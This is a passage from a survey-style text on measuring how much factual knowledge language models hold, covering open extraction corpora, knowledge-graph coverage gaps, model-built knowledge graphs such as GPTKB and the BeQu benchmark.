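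Gashteovski, Wanner and colleagues (2019), in *OPIEC*, ran a newer program, MinIE, on the whole English Wikipedia and obtained 341 million triples. MinIE also attaches notes to a triple. For a sentence in which David Heyman says that Kenneth Branagh will probably not play Gilderoy Lockhart, the output is

(Gilderoy Lockhart, be played by, Kenneth Branagh)

with notes that this is a negated possibility and that Heyman is the source. Without the notes, the triple would be the opposite of what Heyman said. (It would also be true, because Branagh did get the part in the Harry Potter film.)

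About 49% of the triples needed at least one note:

| Type of note | Share of all triples |
|---|---|
| time | 19% |
| place | 18% |
| quantity | 17% |
| possibility | 4% |
| negation | 2% |
| source of the claim | 2% |

Most of these notes concern times, places and amounts, which Wikidata's qualifiers can handle. This is partly because the text comes from an encyclopedia, which, as Gashteovski and colleagues point out, aims at factual statements and so contains few negations or hedges. Text from a cookery forum would probably give different figures. MinIE also has no category for notes about conditions or combined causes, so the table doesn't show how common those are.

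Copying the wording leaves the corpus with 63.9 million different relation phrases, many of them for the same relation. "Marry", "be wife of" and "be husband of", for example, all express a marriage. A single phrase can also stand for many relations. In a cleaned version of the corpus, "be" accounts for 21% of all triples and links pairs that DBpedia connects by 410 different relations. "Have", which MinIE often produces from possessives, corresponds to 330 DBpedia relations, most often author, director and writer.

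Riedel and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2013, called universal schema. They keep both the phrases and the fixed relations, as columns of one large table. Each row is a pair of entities, and a cell is filled if some text or database links the pair in that way. A program learns a vector for every row and column and uses them to predict the empty cells:

P(relation *r* holds for pair *t*) = σ(*v*ᵣ · *v*ₜ)

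The dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If pairs linked by "is a historian at" usually also have the fixed relation "employer", the program can predict "employer" for a new historian. Nobody has to specify in advance which phrase matches which relation. *OpenKI* (2019) describes the method as inferring new relations for a pair from both open extractions and existing graphs.

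Universal schema removes the need to choose between a long list of relations and a tidy one for a probe, but it doesn't provide verified answers. A predicted cell is another program's guess, so someone would have to check it before using it to score a language model.

### How much has no counterpart in a fixed graph

Open extractions can be used to estimate what a fixed graph leaves out. Gashteovski and colleagues took the 5.8 million OPIEC triples whose subject and object both had links to Wikipedia articles, and looked for the same pairs in DBpedia and YAGO. Only 29.7% of the pairs had any relation in either graph. Even this figure overstates the graphs' coverage, because any relation between the pair counts as a match. For example, "be widow of" matches "spouse", and a triple about who runs a company would match one about who founded it.

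Some of the other 70.3% are extraction errors rather than gaps in the graphs. In a random sample of 100 unmatched triples, the program had extracted 60 correctly. This suggests that around 42% of the linked triples (0.703 × 0.60) were correct extractions with no counterpart in the graphs. The comparison cannot show whether a graph lacks the triple or the relation itself, since either would leave the pair unmatched.

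In *On Aligning OpenIE Extractions with Knowledge Bases*, Gashteovski, Gemulla and colleagues (2020) drew 100 correctly extracted triples from the same corpus. An expert judged how well DBpedia's relations could express each triple, whether or not DBpedia recorded that fact.

| What the expert could use | Fully expressible | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fact, with relations that matched the same phrase elsewhere | 29% | 29% | 42% |
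| one fact, with any suitable relation | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| several facts combined | 66% | 20% | 14% |

"Steffi Graf defeated Natasha Zvereva" is partly expressible, because DBpedia has a relation for opponents but none for who won. Combining facts helps with "John F. Kennedy was a grandchild of P. J. Kennedy". DBpedia has no relation for grandchildren, but the expert could write

there is an *x* such that (J. F. Kennedy, parent, *x*) and (*x*, parent, P. J. Kennedy)

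For "sponsored", the expert found nothing suitable.

The survey by Razniewski and colleagues describes this comparison. Its 29% figure for exactly expressible statements comes from the narrowest search, in the top row. The middle row is the most relevant to probes because a cloze prompt normally tests one triple. A probe built on DBpedia's relations could fully test only 42 of the 100 statements, even if DBpedia recorded all of them.

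The expert also checked what DBpedia did record. Combining these results with the bottom row of the table gives, in rounded numbers:

| | Fully recorded | Partly recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully expressible | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| partly expressible | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| not expressible | 0 | 0 | 14 |

DBpedia's relations could fully express 48 of the statements, but DBpedia contained them only in part or not at all. The relations could not fully express another 34. Missing triples were therefore the larger problem in this sample, provided that several facts can be combined to express one statement.

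The 34% figure comes from 100 statements, so it could easily be off by nine points in either direction. Some of the judgements are also generous. "Garrett Davis was Representative from Kentucky" counts as fully expressible through his profession and his state, but those two facts would also fit a representative of another state who had ties to Kentucky.

A more important limit is that the study used only statements that were already triples and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia articles. These criteria would have excluded the fact about the school fees and everything in the table about bread. The share of all knowledge that DBpedia's relations cannot express is probably well above 34%, but it cannot be estimated from this study.

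A larger count would need a program that recognises when a phrase has no counterpart, which Radevski and colleagues found surprisingly difficult. They gave programs a triple from open extraction and a version of Wikidata, and the programs had to tell whether the matching property was present or had been removed. The programs were right 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. For subjects and objects, the best program reached 73% on the larger version of the graph. Radevski and colleagues suspect that the roughly 600 relations in the training data were too few to learn from. Their programs used RoBERTa, so a current model might do much better.

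### Why there is no denominator

Testers can estimate how many triples are missing from a relation in a schema, for instance by counting the awards that a biography mentions. They have no such count for a relation that no schema includes, and nobody knows how many of these relations there are.

The number of relations that no schema includes depends on which phrases count as the same relation. This makes it hard to estimate with capture–recapture, the method used to estimate the number of fish in a pond, because that method requires knowing whether an item in the second sample was also in the first. Someone would first have to decide whether "is married to" and "is the wife of" are the same relation. "Be guitarist of" and "be drummer of" raise the same difficulty. DBpedia files both under a general relation for associated musical artists, while another designer might make them two relations,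 or use one relation for membership with the instrument as a qualifier. All three choices are reasonable, and each gives a different total.

Without an agreed total number of true facts, a tester cannot even set limits on coverage. In the earlier example, the graph recorded 40% of the true facts and the model answered 80% of those correctly, so coverage had to lie between 32% and 92%. Once the domain includes unlisted relations, the share that the graph records is unknown. If it were 10%, the same 80% score would put coverage between 8% and 98%.

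Petroni and colleagues designed the LAMA probe to hide the object of a triple and never the relation, and they give two reasons. Relation phrases usually take several vocabulary entries, which their test could not handle. Even if it could, people can express one relation in many ways, so it is unclear which wording should be the gold standard and how to measure accuracy. For (Douglas Adams, ___, BBC), "worked for", "was employed by" and "wrote for" are all sensible answers, and the last is arguably a different fact.

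Current models produce phrases of any length, so the technical reason no longer applies, but the lack of an agreed answer is still a problem. As a result, a probe like LAMA always supplies the relation and tests only whether the model can complete it. The relations a model would use by itself are visible only when it writes its own triples.

Coverage can also be measured against the questions people ask. A search log is finite, so its questions can be counted without deciding how many relations they contain. *QA Is the New KR* (2022) cites two examples. One study kept only the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, that were likely to be answerable from Wikidata. These were fewer than 7,000 of the 307,000 training questions, or about 2%. For WebQuestions, crowd workers tried to answer 100,000 suggested searches using only Freebase, and fewer than 7,000 made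 it into the final dataset.

Neither figure isolates the schema gap, because a question may have dropped out over a missing triple, disagreement among the workers, or some unrelated filter. Still, losses this large make it doubtful that a score on Wikidata's relations would predict how well a model answers ordinary searches. Search logs are also biased, since people rarely look up what they already know, such as what ponds are for.

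### How the list of relations decides a ranking

The choice of relations can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose the overall score is the plain average over relations, as in LAMA. Model A scores 90% on every geographic relation and 30% on hobbies, while model B scores 60% on every geographic relation and 70% on hobbies.

| Relations in the probe | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| one geographic, hobbies | 60% | 65% |
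| two geographic, hobbies | 70% | 63.3% |
| three geographic, hobbies | 75% | 62.5% |
| three geographic only | 90% | 60% |

With *g* geographic relations and one for hobbies, A's lead in percentage points is

(90*g* + 30) ÷ (*g* + 1) − (60*g* + 70) ÷ (*g* + 1) = (30*g* − 40) ÷ (*g* + 1)

This is negative when *g* is 1 and positive when *g* is 2 or more. Every row uses the same models, with the same accuracy on each relation.

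Designers can add geographic relations without adding much new knowledge. LAMA, for example, has separate relations for a place's country, continent and administrative area. Combining them into one location relation would cut their weight to a third. Weighting relations by their number of questions doesn't necessarily help. KAMEL has 200 questions for each relation, so three geographic relations would still count three times as much as one.

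The case in the bottom row of the table is the hardest to notice in practice. If the schema has no relation for hobbies, the probe can't show that B does better on them, so A's 30-point lead looks decisive. A tester who has the hobby scores can at least try weighting the relations differently.

### When a fixed schema is enough

The best argument for a fixed schema is that other people can check the results. Safavi and Koutra list consistent, interpretable answers among the advantages of schemas. A Wikidata property has a number, a definition and examples of correct use, so two laboratories that test "place of birth" are testing the same relation. Anyone who doubts a recorded answer can look it up.

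Open phrases offer much less of this. A tester who finds the relation "have" in a triple may have to return to the source sentence to learn whether it refers to a film's director or a person's car. The triples are also less reliable. Gashteovski and colleagues judged 71% of a random sample of 500 triples from the full OPIEC corpus to be correct extractions. Titles cause some of the errors. For example, the title of the musical *Zip Goes a Million* can become a triple in which somebody called Zip "goes" a million.

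For some purposes, a fixed schema is enough. A company that wants a model to fill in missing headquarters and owners in its database needs to test it only on those relations. A laboratory that wants to know whether further training has made a model forget facts can test it on the same list before and after. A lower score afterwards is evidence of a change if the answer format isn't responsible, although the model may also have forgotten facts not on the list.

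A fixed schema alone can't support a claim about how much a model knows in general, or a ranking of models for uses that its relations don't represent. Publishing the score for each relation makes such a ranking easier to judge. A model that leads on every listed relation stays ahead however those relations are weighted, but if the lead changes from relation to relation, as with models A and B, the overall winner depends on which relations the designer included.

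## Extracting a model's own knowledge graph

A tester can ask a model to write its own triples instead of choosing the relations in advance. If the model had learned who paid for Douglas Adams's schooling, it could use "paid school fees of" as a relation even if no one had proposed it. The result is a knowledge graph of one model's output, including its errors.

### Relations first, then objects

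Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built knowledge graphs from GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. They started with one subject, called the seed, and prompted GPT-3 for the relations that apply to it. For Alan Turing, these might include "educated at" and "place of birth". They then prompted it for the objects of one of these relations, such as King's College and Sherborne School for "educated at". The objects can also become subjects, though Cohen and colleagues stopped after one or two rounds.

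Much of the method aims to keep out false statements. The prompt for objects includes examples whose answer is "Don't know", based on questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. For instance, if the model names the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, that question can become one of them. Cohen and colleagues also ask about each relation in several wordings, such as "occupation" and "profession", and keep an object only if at least two wordings produce it. They report that 82–92% of the resulting facts were correct.

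GPT-3 did not choose relations entirely freely, because the prompt for relations begins with seven solved examples from Wikidata that show the kind of answer expected. One example lists 18 relations for the painter René Magritte, from "ethnic group" to "represented by". GPT-3 still went beyond the examples at times. For sports teams, it repeatedly suggested "mascot" and "largest win", which Cohen and colleagues describe as facts outside Wikidata. But Wikidata has a property for mascots (P822), so at least one of these is a missing triple, not a relation outside the schema.

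Cohen and colleagues could not calculate coverage, because there is no list of everything true about a subject. They report the number of verified facts instead, which they call "recall without the denominator". The graphs were also small, averaging about 70 triples per seed according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025).

### GPTKB: asking for everything at once

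Asking separately about every relation is too slow for a graph of everything a model knows. Hu and colleagues combined the two prompts into one and used it millions of times to build GPTKB, a graph of the knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose a seed.** Theirs was Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945.
2. **Ask for all known triples.** The prompt says that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The model should return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.
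3. **Find the named entities among the objects.** The same model decides which objects are names of particular things, such as people, organisations and works of art. MIT, where Bush worked, is one. Dates and long phrases are not.
4. **Repeat.** Each new named entity becomes a subject. The process reaches Alan Turing in two steps from Bush and Kyoto in three.
5. **Merge the duplicates.** The model's answers contain "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", for example, which all mean the same thing.

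They stopped after ten rounds. By then they had asked GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million subjects, and it had returned facts for half of them. The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

For the merging, a separate program turns each relation name into a vector, so that names with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then goes through the names from the most to the least common. It compares each name with all the more common ones and merges it into the most similar of them if their similarity is above a threshold:

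threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this name) ÷ log(uses of the commonest name)

The similarity threshold ranges from 0.75 to 0.95. The most common name, "instance_of", has about 3.1 million uses, so a name with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of about 0.86. Names with fewer than about 3,000 uses need only 0.75, and names with more than about 25,000 need 0.95. Rare names therefore disappear more easily, which is sensible if most are variants of common ones, but it also puts unusual relations at the greatest risk.

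### What GPT-4o-mini wrote

GPTKB contains 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. After merging, it has 567,000 relations, dozens of times the number of properties in Wikidata.

To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues had another language model compare each of 1,000 triples with five web search results. The model judged 31% of the triples confirmed by the results, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. The share of true triples could therefore be anywhere from about a third to over nine tenths, depending on how many of the plausible ones are true. In a similar but smaller test, web results confirmed 78% of the triples from GPT-4o and 38% of those from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but Hu and colleagues estimated that a full run with GPT-4o would cost about $825,000.

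They also searched Wikidata for 2,000 of the subjects and found no match for 69.5%. A separate estimate, averaged over the ten rounds, is 63%. Some of the unmatched subjects are real things that Wikidata lacks, but others probably don't exist. In another sample, 17% of entities could not be verified on the web. If none of these unverified entities are in Wikidata, they would make up about a quarter of the unmatched subjects.

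The graph is also heavily skewed towards English-speaking countries. It lists "American" as a nationality 119,000 times and "British" 35,000 times, but "Indian" only 7,000 times and "Chinese" 3,000. Hu and colleagues consider this skew stronger than Wikidata's. A later graph built from GPT-4.1 has a similar skew. Ghosh and colleagues report that 31.5% of its nationality statements are American, 3.6% Indian and about 1% Chinese. The prompts were in English, which may have added to the effect of the training text.

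### Are the new relations really new?

Hu and colleagues name three GPTKB relations that they say Wikidata does not model at all: "historical_significance" (342,000 triples), "art_style" (84,000) and "hobbies" (24,000). They don't explain whether they compared only the names or also the meanings, and Wikidata has properties that come close to at least two of the three:

| GPTKB relation | Nearest Wikidata properties | What may be new |
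|---|---|---|
| art_style | "movement" (P135), "architectural style" (P149) | styles that belong to no movement |
| hobbies | "interested in" (P2650) | the difference between a hobby and a professional interest |
| historical_significance | "significant event" (P793) | most of it, since this is a judgement and not an event |

Wikidata can already record that Claude Monet belonged to Impressionism, so many of the "art_style" triples probably need no new property. "Historical_significance" is the best candidate for a relation that Wikidata lacks. Its objects are presumably short explanations of why something mattered, which are hard to express as links to other entries.

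The graph built from GPT-4.1 includes similar cases. Ghosh and colleagues point out that "soft" relations about achievements, such as "notableWork" and "notableFor", are much more prominent in it than in Wikidata. Wikidata does have a property called "notable work" (P800), so for that relation only the emphasis is new. They also found unexpectedly many dates in 1753 and 1758, the years when Carl Linnaeus published his names for plants and animals. Most of these dates have the relation "describedYear". Few testers would have thought to ask about this, although Wikidata also has a property for the year in which a species' scientific name was published (P574).

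Models have probably learned from Wikipedia's fact boxes and from Wikidata itself, which would explain this overlap. GPT-4.1 even produced image file names as objects of relations such as "logo" and "coatOfArms". When asked about the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a Llama model answered that he was an instance of "Q5", Wikidata's code for a human. A model that chooses its own relations may therefore be partly repeating Wikidata's.

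GPTKB shows that a model will produce many triples under relations that LAMA and KAMEL never test, but not how many of its 567,000 relations are missing from Wikidata. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of the relations and check whether Wikidata's properties can express each one, as Gashteovski and colleagues did for open extractions and DBpedia.

### How many relations does a model use?

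Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the procedure with GPT-4.1, at a cost of about $14,000. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, then changed the method for GPTKB 2.0, whose triples come from GPT-5.1. The number of relations fell each time:

| Version | Triples | Relation names before merging | Relations after merging | Share left | Triples per relation |
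|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | 101 million | 788,000 | 567,000 | 72% | 178 |
| v1.5 (GPT-4.1) | 100 million | 936,000 | 381,000 | 41% | 262 |
| 2.0 (GPT-5.1) | 38.4 million | about 823,500 | 207,600 | 25% | 185 |

GPT-4.1 used more relation names than GPT-4o-mini but had a third fewer relations after merging. The name count for version 2.0 is the number of times the program had to match a new relation name, which should be close to the number of different names.

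Version 2.0 merges relations while it builds the graph. When a new relation name appears, the program finds the most similar existing relations and gives their descriptions and the new triple to a language model, which selects one of them or labels the relation as new. Version 2.0 has only a quarter as many relation names as the first GPTKB, but it also has far fewer triples, so the ratio of relations to triples is about the same.

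Both methods make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues found that version 1.5 had merged "founder", which links a company to a person, with "founder of", which links a person to a company. A manual check of version 2.0 found that 89% of its relation merges were correct and that 91% of the relations it had kept separate were distinct.

Even perfect merging would not make the number of relations match the number of kinds of fact a model knows. Version 2.0 contains the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). A triple links only two things, but a distance involves two places and a number, so the model put Dresden into the name of the relation. "distanceToLeipzig" would be another relation, and so on for every city. These relations should stay separate because they mean different things, but a hundred of them would still express only one kind of fact.

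A single setting for merging entities can greatly change the size of the graph. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a tool that lets anyone build a graph like this on a chosen topic. A Llama model's graph of ancient Babylon averaged 662 entities with the standard setting and 1,104 with a more cautious one, which merges two names only if they are very similar. The cautious merges were more often correct (87% against 73%), but they left more duplicates in the graph.

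### Does the process end, and can it be repeated?

Each of the three large graphs comes from a single run. To see what a second run would produce, Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, built much smaller graphs on three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They added an instruction to return nothing for subjects outside the topic.

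With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all 30 runs (ten per topic) ended when the model had no new entities left to describe. A run on Babylon took about three hours and produced around 1,670 entities. But runs in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped them. In the Italian run, the model kept generating longer names for the same thing, such as "the government of Elam" and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

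Of the five models the researchers ran on their own hardware, only gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 finished the extraction. Llama 4 Scout had produced an average of 440,000 entities when the researchers stopped it, and DeepSeek-R1 had reached 190,000. Teuken, a small European model, got stuck repeatedly adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian king's name.

Whether a run ends may also depend on details of the set-up. When Giordano and colleagues repeated the Babylon test with GPTKB Studio, Llama 3.3 finished in both German and Italian. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in the earlier study, was still running when it reached a six-hour limit.

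Runs that ended were similar in size but differed in content. Giordano and Razniewski measured the exact overlap between two runs as Ilievski and colleagues did for graphs, dividing the names in both by the names in either. For entities in the Babylon runs, this was 0.33. They interpret it as about a third of the entities matching exactly, but that is a third of the two lists combined. If both runs have the same length, the share of one run's entities that also appear in the other is

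2 × 0.33 ÷ (1 + 0.33) ≈ 50%

so about half of each run came back word for word. Counting names that are nearly the same raises this to 58%. Relation names were somewhat more stable, with an overlap of 0.43, or about 60% of each run's names.

They then changed one condition at a time:

| What differed between the Babylon runs | Exact overlap of entities | Exact or near matches |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.33 | 58% |
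| the seed | 0.33 | 58% |
| more randomness in the model's answers | 0.32 | 57% |
| the model (only those that finished) | 0.27 | 50% |
| the language (translated into English) | 0.06 | 28% |

The seed makes no visible difference, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that starting from Vannevar Bush was harmless. Language makes the most difference, although machine translation errors account for some of it. The study did not vary the wording of the prompt.

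Runs can differ because the process queries the model only about entities that have already come up. In two of the ten runs, for example, GPT-4.1-mini produced seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, but in the other eight it produced none. The lack of triples in any one of those eight runs doesn't mean the model had no knowledge of the creature, because the program may never have queried the model about it.

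Well-known entities were more stable across runs. Among the entities with the most Wikidata statements, 72% had an exact or near match in another run, compared with 49% of entities without a Wikidata entry. So the part of the graph that goes beyond Wikidata, the main reason for building it, is also the least repeatable.

Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining several runs. When they kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs and compared the result with another three runs, the match rate rose to 75%. But this left only about 640 of the original 1,670 entities, and the ones removed were probably more obscure than the ones kept.

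### The case for "epistemic twins"

*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper by the researchers behind GPTKB, makes the general argument for this method. It proposes that researchers build large, readable approximations of what a model knows or believes, called "twins", which they could examine with ordinary database tools. According to Giordano and colleagues, the paper also argues that developers should eventually release a twin with each model, much as they now publish model cards describing a model's uses and limits.

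The argument starts from the objection that fixed questions have an availability bias, because testers ask about the topics that come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used this term in 1973 for people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. *Epistemic Twins* extends the objection to interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, because researchers there must also know what to look for.

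A twin also lets researchers count the entities a model knows about, which is more reliable than asking the model. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew more about Chinese or Canadian entities. It answered that it probably knew more about Chinese ones, but the GPT-4.1 graph has more than three times as many Canadian entities.

However, the counts show what a model mentions, which can differ from what it knows. GPTKB has 15,000 statements that someone is female and 8,000 that someone is male, yet more of the people in it have typically male first names (47%) than female ones (37%). GPT-4o-mini seems to have mentioned gender more often for women. In v1.5, only 22% of the people have a recorded gender, and "female" is again more common. In v2.0, "male" is twice as common as "female". Judging by these totals alone, a reader might think that OpenAI's models had learned about many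 more men.

Open-ended requests therefore have a kind of availability bias. The model lists what the prompt brings up most readily, and people can't easily tell which facts it left out. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the spouse statements in v1.5 also appear in the other direction. When they asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right person only 9% of the time. Most of these gaps were therefore facts the model couldn't recall even when asked, though WikiProfile suggests that a model may still have stored a fact it can't recall in reverse.

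### Invented entities and changing judges

A model that writes its own graph can invent a subject and then describe it in detail, whereas a fixed probe uses subjects that exist. GPT-4o-mini, for example, produced "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", and added false numbers to real names. Each invented entity can become the next subject, so errors can multiply.

Newer models appear to make fewer of these errors. The share of entities that could not be verified fell from 17% in the first GPTKB to 11% in version 1.5 and 2% in version 2.0 (1% according to an automated judge). The share of triples judged true rose from 31% to 75.5% and then to more than 90%. But the judging also changed. For version 2.0, the judge saw a description of each subject and could write its own web searches. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share judged true fell from 92.8%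 to 80% without the descriptions. Some of that drop is expected, because a judge can't check a triple about "Munich" without knowing whether it means the city or the film. But a language model wrote the descriptions, so they could also mislead the judge.

Most of the errors in v1.5 were about real things. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify as correct and found that 64% had the wrong object, such as a politician listed under the wrong congressional district. In another 18%, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or didn't exist. The remaining 18% had a strange relation, probably because of bad merging. For instance, one triple listed a television series' film-database catalogue number as the series' "method".

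### What the request determines

The prompt influences how much a model writes. The first GPTKB prompt mentioned "5 or 10" facts for less popular subjects and "50 to 100" for very popular ones. As a result, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, with most of the others close to one of these numbers. These counts probably don't measure how much GPT-4o-mini knows about each subject. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times with the same prompt, 52 of the answers had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38.

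Models also differ in how much they write for the same request. In a short test on Babylon with GPTKB Studio, Llama 3.3 gave about 10 triples per subject and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave 106. DeepSeek's triples may split facts more finely, repeat each other or include more guesses, so the counts don't measure how much knowledge each model contains.

For these reasons, Hu and colleagues and Giordano and colleagues describe their graphs as a lower bound on what a model knows. This is reasonable for a count of correct, distinct statements, because a better prompt might bring out more. The raw total of 101 million triples is not a lower bound, since it includes false statements and duplicates. Some correct statements may also be lucky guesses, as in a cloze probe.

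The method has no fixed list of relations, but it still limits subjects to the kind found in an encyclopedia. The prompt requires the model to return an empty list for anything that is not a named entity. Hu and colleagues needed this rule because their early attempts drifted into translations and facts about words. But it also excludes subjects such as ponds, bread and jokes, and so nearly everything in ConceptNet. Version 2.0 is stricter still, accepting only English names in Latin script as new subjects.

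Finally, the model still has to answer in triples. GPTKB has no equivalent of Wikidata's qualifiers, and Hu and colleagues used a fixed output format partly to stop the model from adding them. GPT-4o-mini could output that George C. Scott was married to Colleen Dewhurst, but it had nowhere to put the years of the marriage. If loaves were allowed as subjects, it could invent any relation for the flat loaf of bread, but it would still have no good way to express that old yeast and a short rising time were both necessary.

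An extracted graph can reveal relations that a fixed probe would miss, but it can't provide the total needed to calculate coverage. The BeQu benchmark instead compares a model's open-ended answers with a reference corpus.

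## Open-ended answers scored against a reference corpus

BeQu, short for "Beyond Questions", uses the same open-ended request as GPTKB but scores the answers against reference documents. Giordano and Razniewski collected documents about thousands of subjects, prompted 20 models to state everything they could about a sample of those subjects, and compared the answers with the documents. The facts in the documents provide a total against which to measure the answers, which an extracted graph lacks. The researchers call the result "stated knowledge" because the request leaves the selection of facts to the model.

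Earlier checks of free text, such as FActScore (2023) and VeriScore (2024), also split an answer into claims and looked for evidence for each one. However, they measured only precision, so a model could score well by writing very little.

### One house, scored in both directions

The subjects are 10,000 random Wikipedia articles, each with at least 2,000 characters of text and ten Wikidata statements. For each subject, the reference corpus contains the article and up to 20 web documents. A language model extracted about 1.1 million reference triples from the articles and the short search-engine snippets for the web documents.

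A second language model, Google's Gemma 4, acts as the judge in two directions:

precision = the model's triples that the corpus supports ÷ all the model's triples

recall = reference triples that the model's triples support ÷ all reference triples

To measure precision, a program finds the ten passages most similar to a triple, and the judge decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open ("neutral"). To measure recall, the judge compares one reference triple with everything the model wrote about the subject. F1 combines precision and recall, as in KAMEL.

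One of the subjects is the Donald L. Conner House, a private home in Midland, Michigan. Suppose a model writes five statements about it (this answer is invented):

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| is in Midland, Michigan | supported |
| dates from 1936 | supported |
| is on the National Register of Historic Places | supported |
| its architect was Bruce Goff | contradicted |
| has three bedrooms | neutral |

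Precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The claim about bedrooms counts against the model even if the house does have three. Suppose the reference has eight facts: the three supported ones, the real architect (Alden B. Dow), the International Style, the flat roof, the single storey and the two-car garage. Recall is then 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%, and F1 is about 0.46.

In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 actually made the mistake about the architect, attributing the house to Goff, and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only five triples and left out the architect, the date and the address. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave all three. The address is hard to score because published descriptions of the house give both 402 Lingle Lane and 2705 Manor Street, and the judge is instructed to answer "neutral" when passages conflict.

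### The ranking

Giordano and Razniewski tested the models on 500 of the 10,000 subjects, five times each, and judged 1,000 triples per run in each direction. These are four of the 20 models:

| Model | Triples per subject | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0 | 55.1% | 24.6% | 0.340 |
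| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 15.6 | 27.6% | 5.6% | 0.093 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1 and the highest recall. The highest precision of any model was 92.8%. Models that produced more triples did not generally have a higher F1. Qwen 3.5 27B produced the most, at 60 per subject, and ranked 12th.

The order at the top depends on how precision is scored. An earlier version of the paper reported the same recall for Gemini 3 Flash but a precision of only 39.3%, which put GPT-5.4 first. F1 also weights precision and recall equally by convention, so someone who wants few errors would still choose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3 Flash.

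BeQu improves on closed-world scoring by separating neutral triples from contradicted ones. Across all models, the judge found 64% of the triples supported, 24% neutral and 12% contradicted. If the verdicts are right, between 12% and 36% of the triples were false. The precision score doesn't use this distinction, since it counts neutral triples as misses.

Precision also gives no extra credit for detail. "Designed by an American architect" scores the same as "designed by Alden B. Dow", though recall would penalise the vaguer statement. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) tests for this vagueness by pairing each correct answer with more generic substitutes, to show whether a model retreats to a safe but uninformative answer. It also replaces some subjects with made-up ones that a model can't have memorised, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the subject.

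### Does low recall mean missing knowledge?

A model with 35% recall may not encode the other 65% of the facts, or it may encode some of them but leave them out of its answers. Several of BeQu's results suggest that such omissions account for part of the gap.

On 200 subjects scored by an earlier judge, F1 for OpenAI's models rose from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5, but it fell from 0.453 for GPT-5.1 to 0.284 for GPT-5.2 along the way. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision in the family. The drop is much more likely to reflect more cautious or more concise answers than a large loss of knowledge about the world.

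GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any of nine other categories, such as places and events. Giordano and Razniewski suspect deliberate abstention, possibly a side effect of safety training. But the blanks explain only part of GPT-5.4's low recall on people, which was 13.5%. Without them it would be

13.5% ÷ 0.68 ≈ 20%

which is still only half of its 39.6% recall on events. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout also had their lowest F1 on people, so the people in the sample may simply be obscure.

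The prompt's rule against subjects that are not named entities may also cause some blanks, because a model that follows instructions closely could apply it to a plant or a scientific concept.

The third piece of evidence is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. It made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.6:

| Effort | Empty answers (of 500) | Triples per subject | Precision | Recall |
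|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 90 | 11.0 | 85.3% | 17.2% |
| high | 15 | 23.3 | 76.9% | 30.6% |

Giordano and Razniewski interpret this as greater willingness to state facts. The 75 subjects that no longer had blank answers are 15% of the sample, so at the average recall of 30.6% they would add about 4.6 points of the 13.4-point gain. The rest came from longer answers about other subjects.

More thinking may have helped Claude recall facts, as it did for the models in WikiProfile, so willingness may not be the only reason for those longer answers. At low effort, Claude returned a reasoning trace for only 60 of the 500 subjects, so it usually seems to have answered without thinking. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effort setting changed F1 by no more than 0.03.

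Asking for more triples raised GPT-5.4's recall only a little, from about 21% to 27%. The smallest request suggested 5–10 triples for popular subjects and one for obscure ones, and the largest suggested 100–200 and 10–20. The increase would probably have been larger if the model had been leaving out most of the facts it could produce to keep its answer short.

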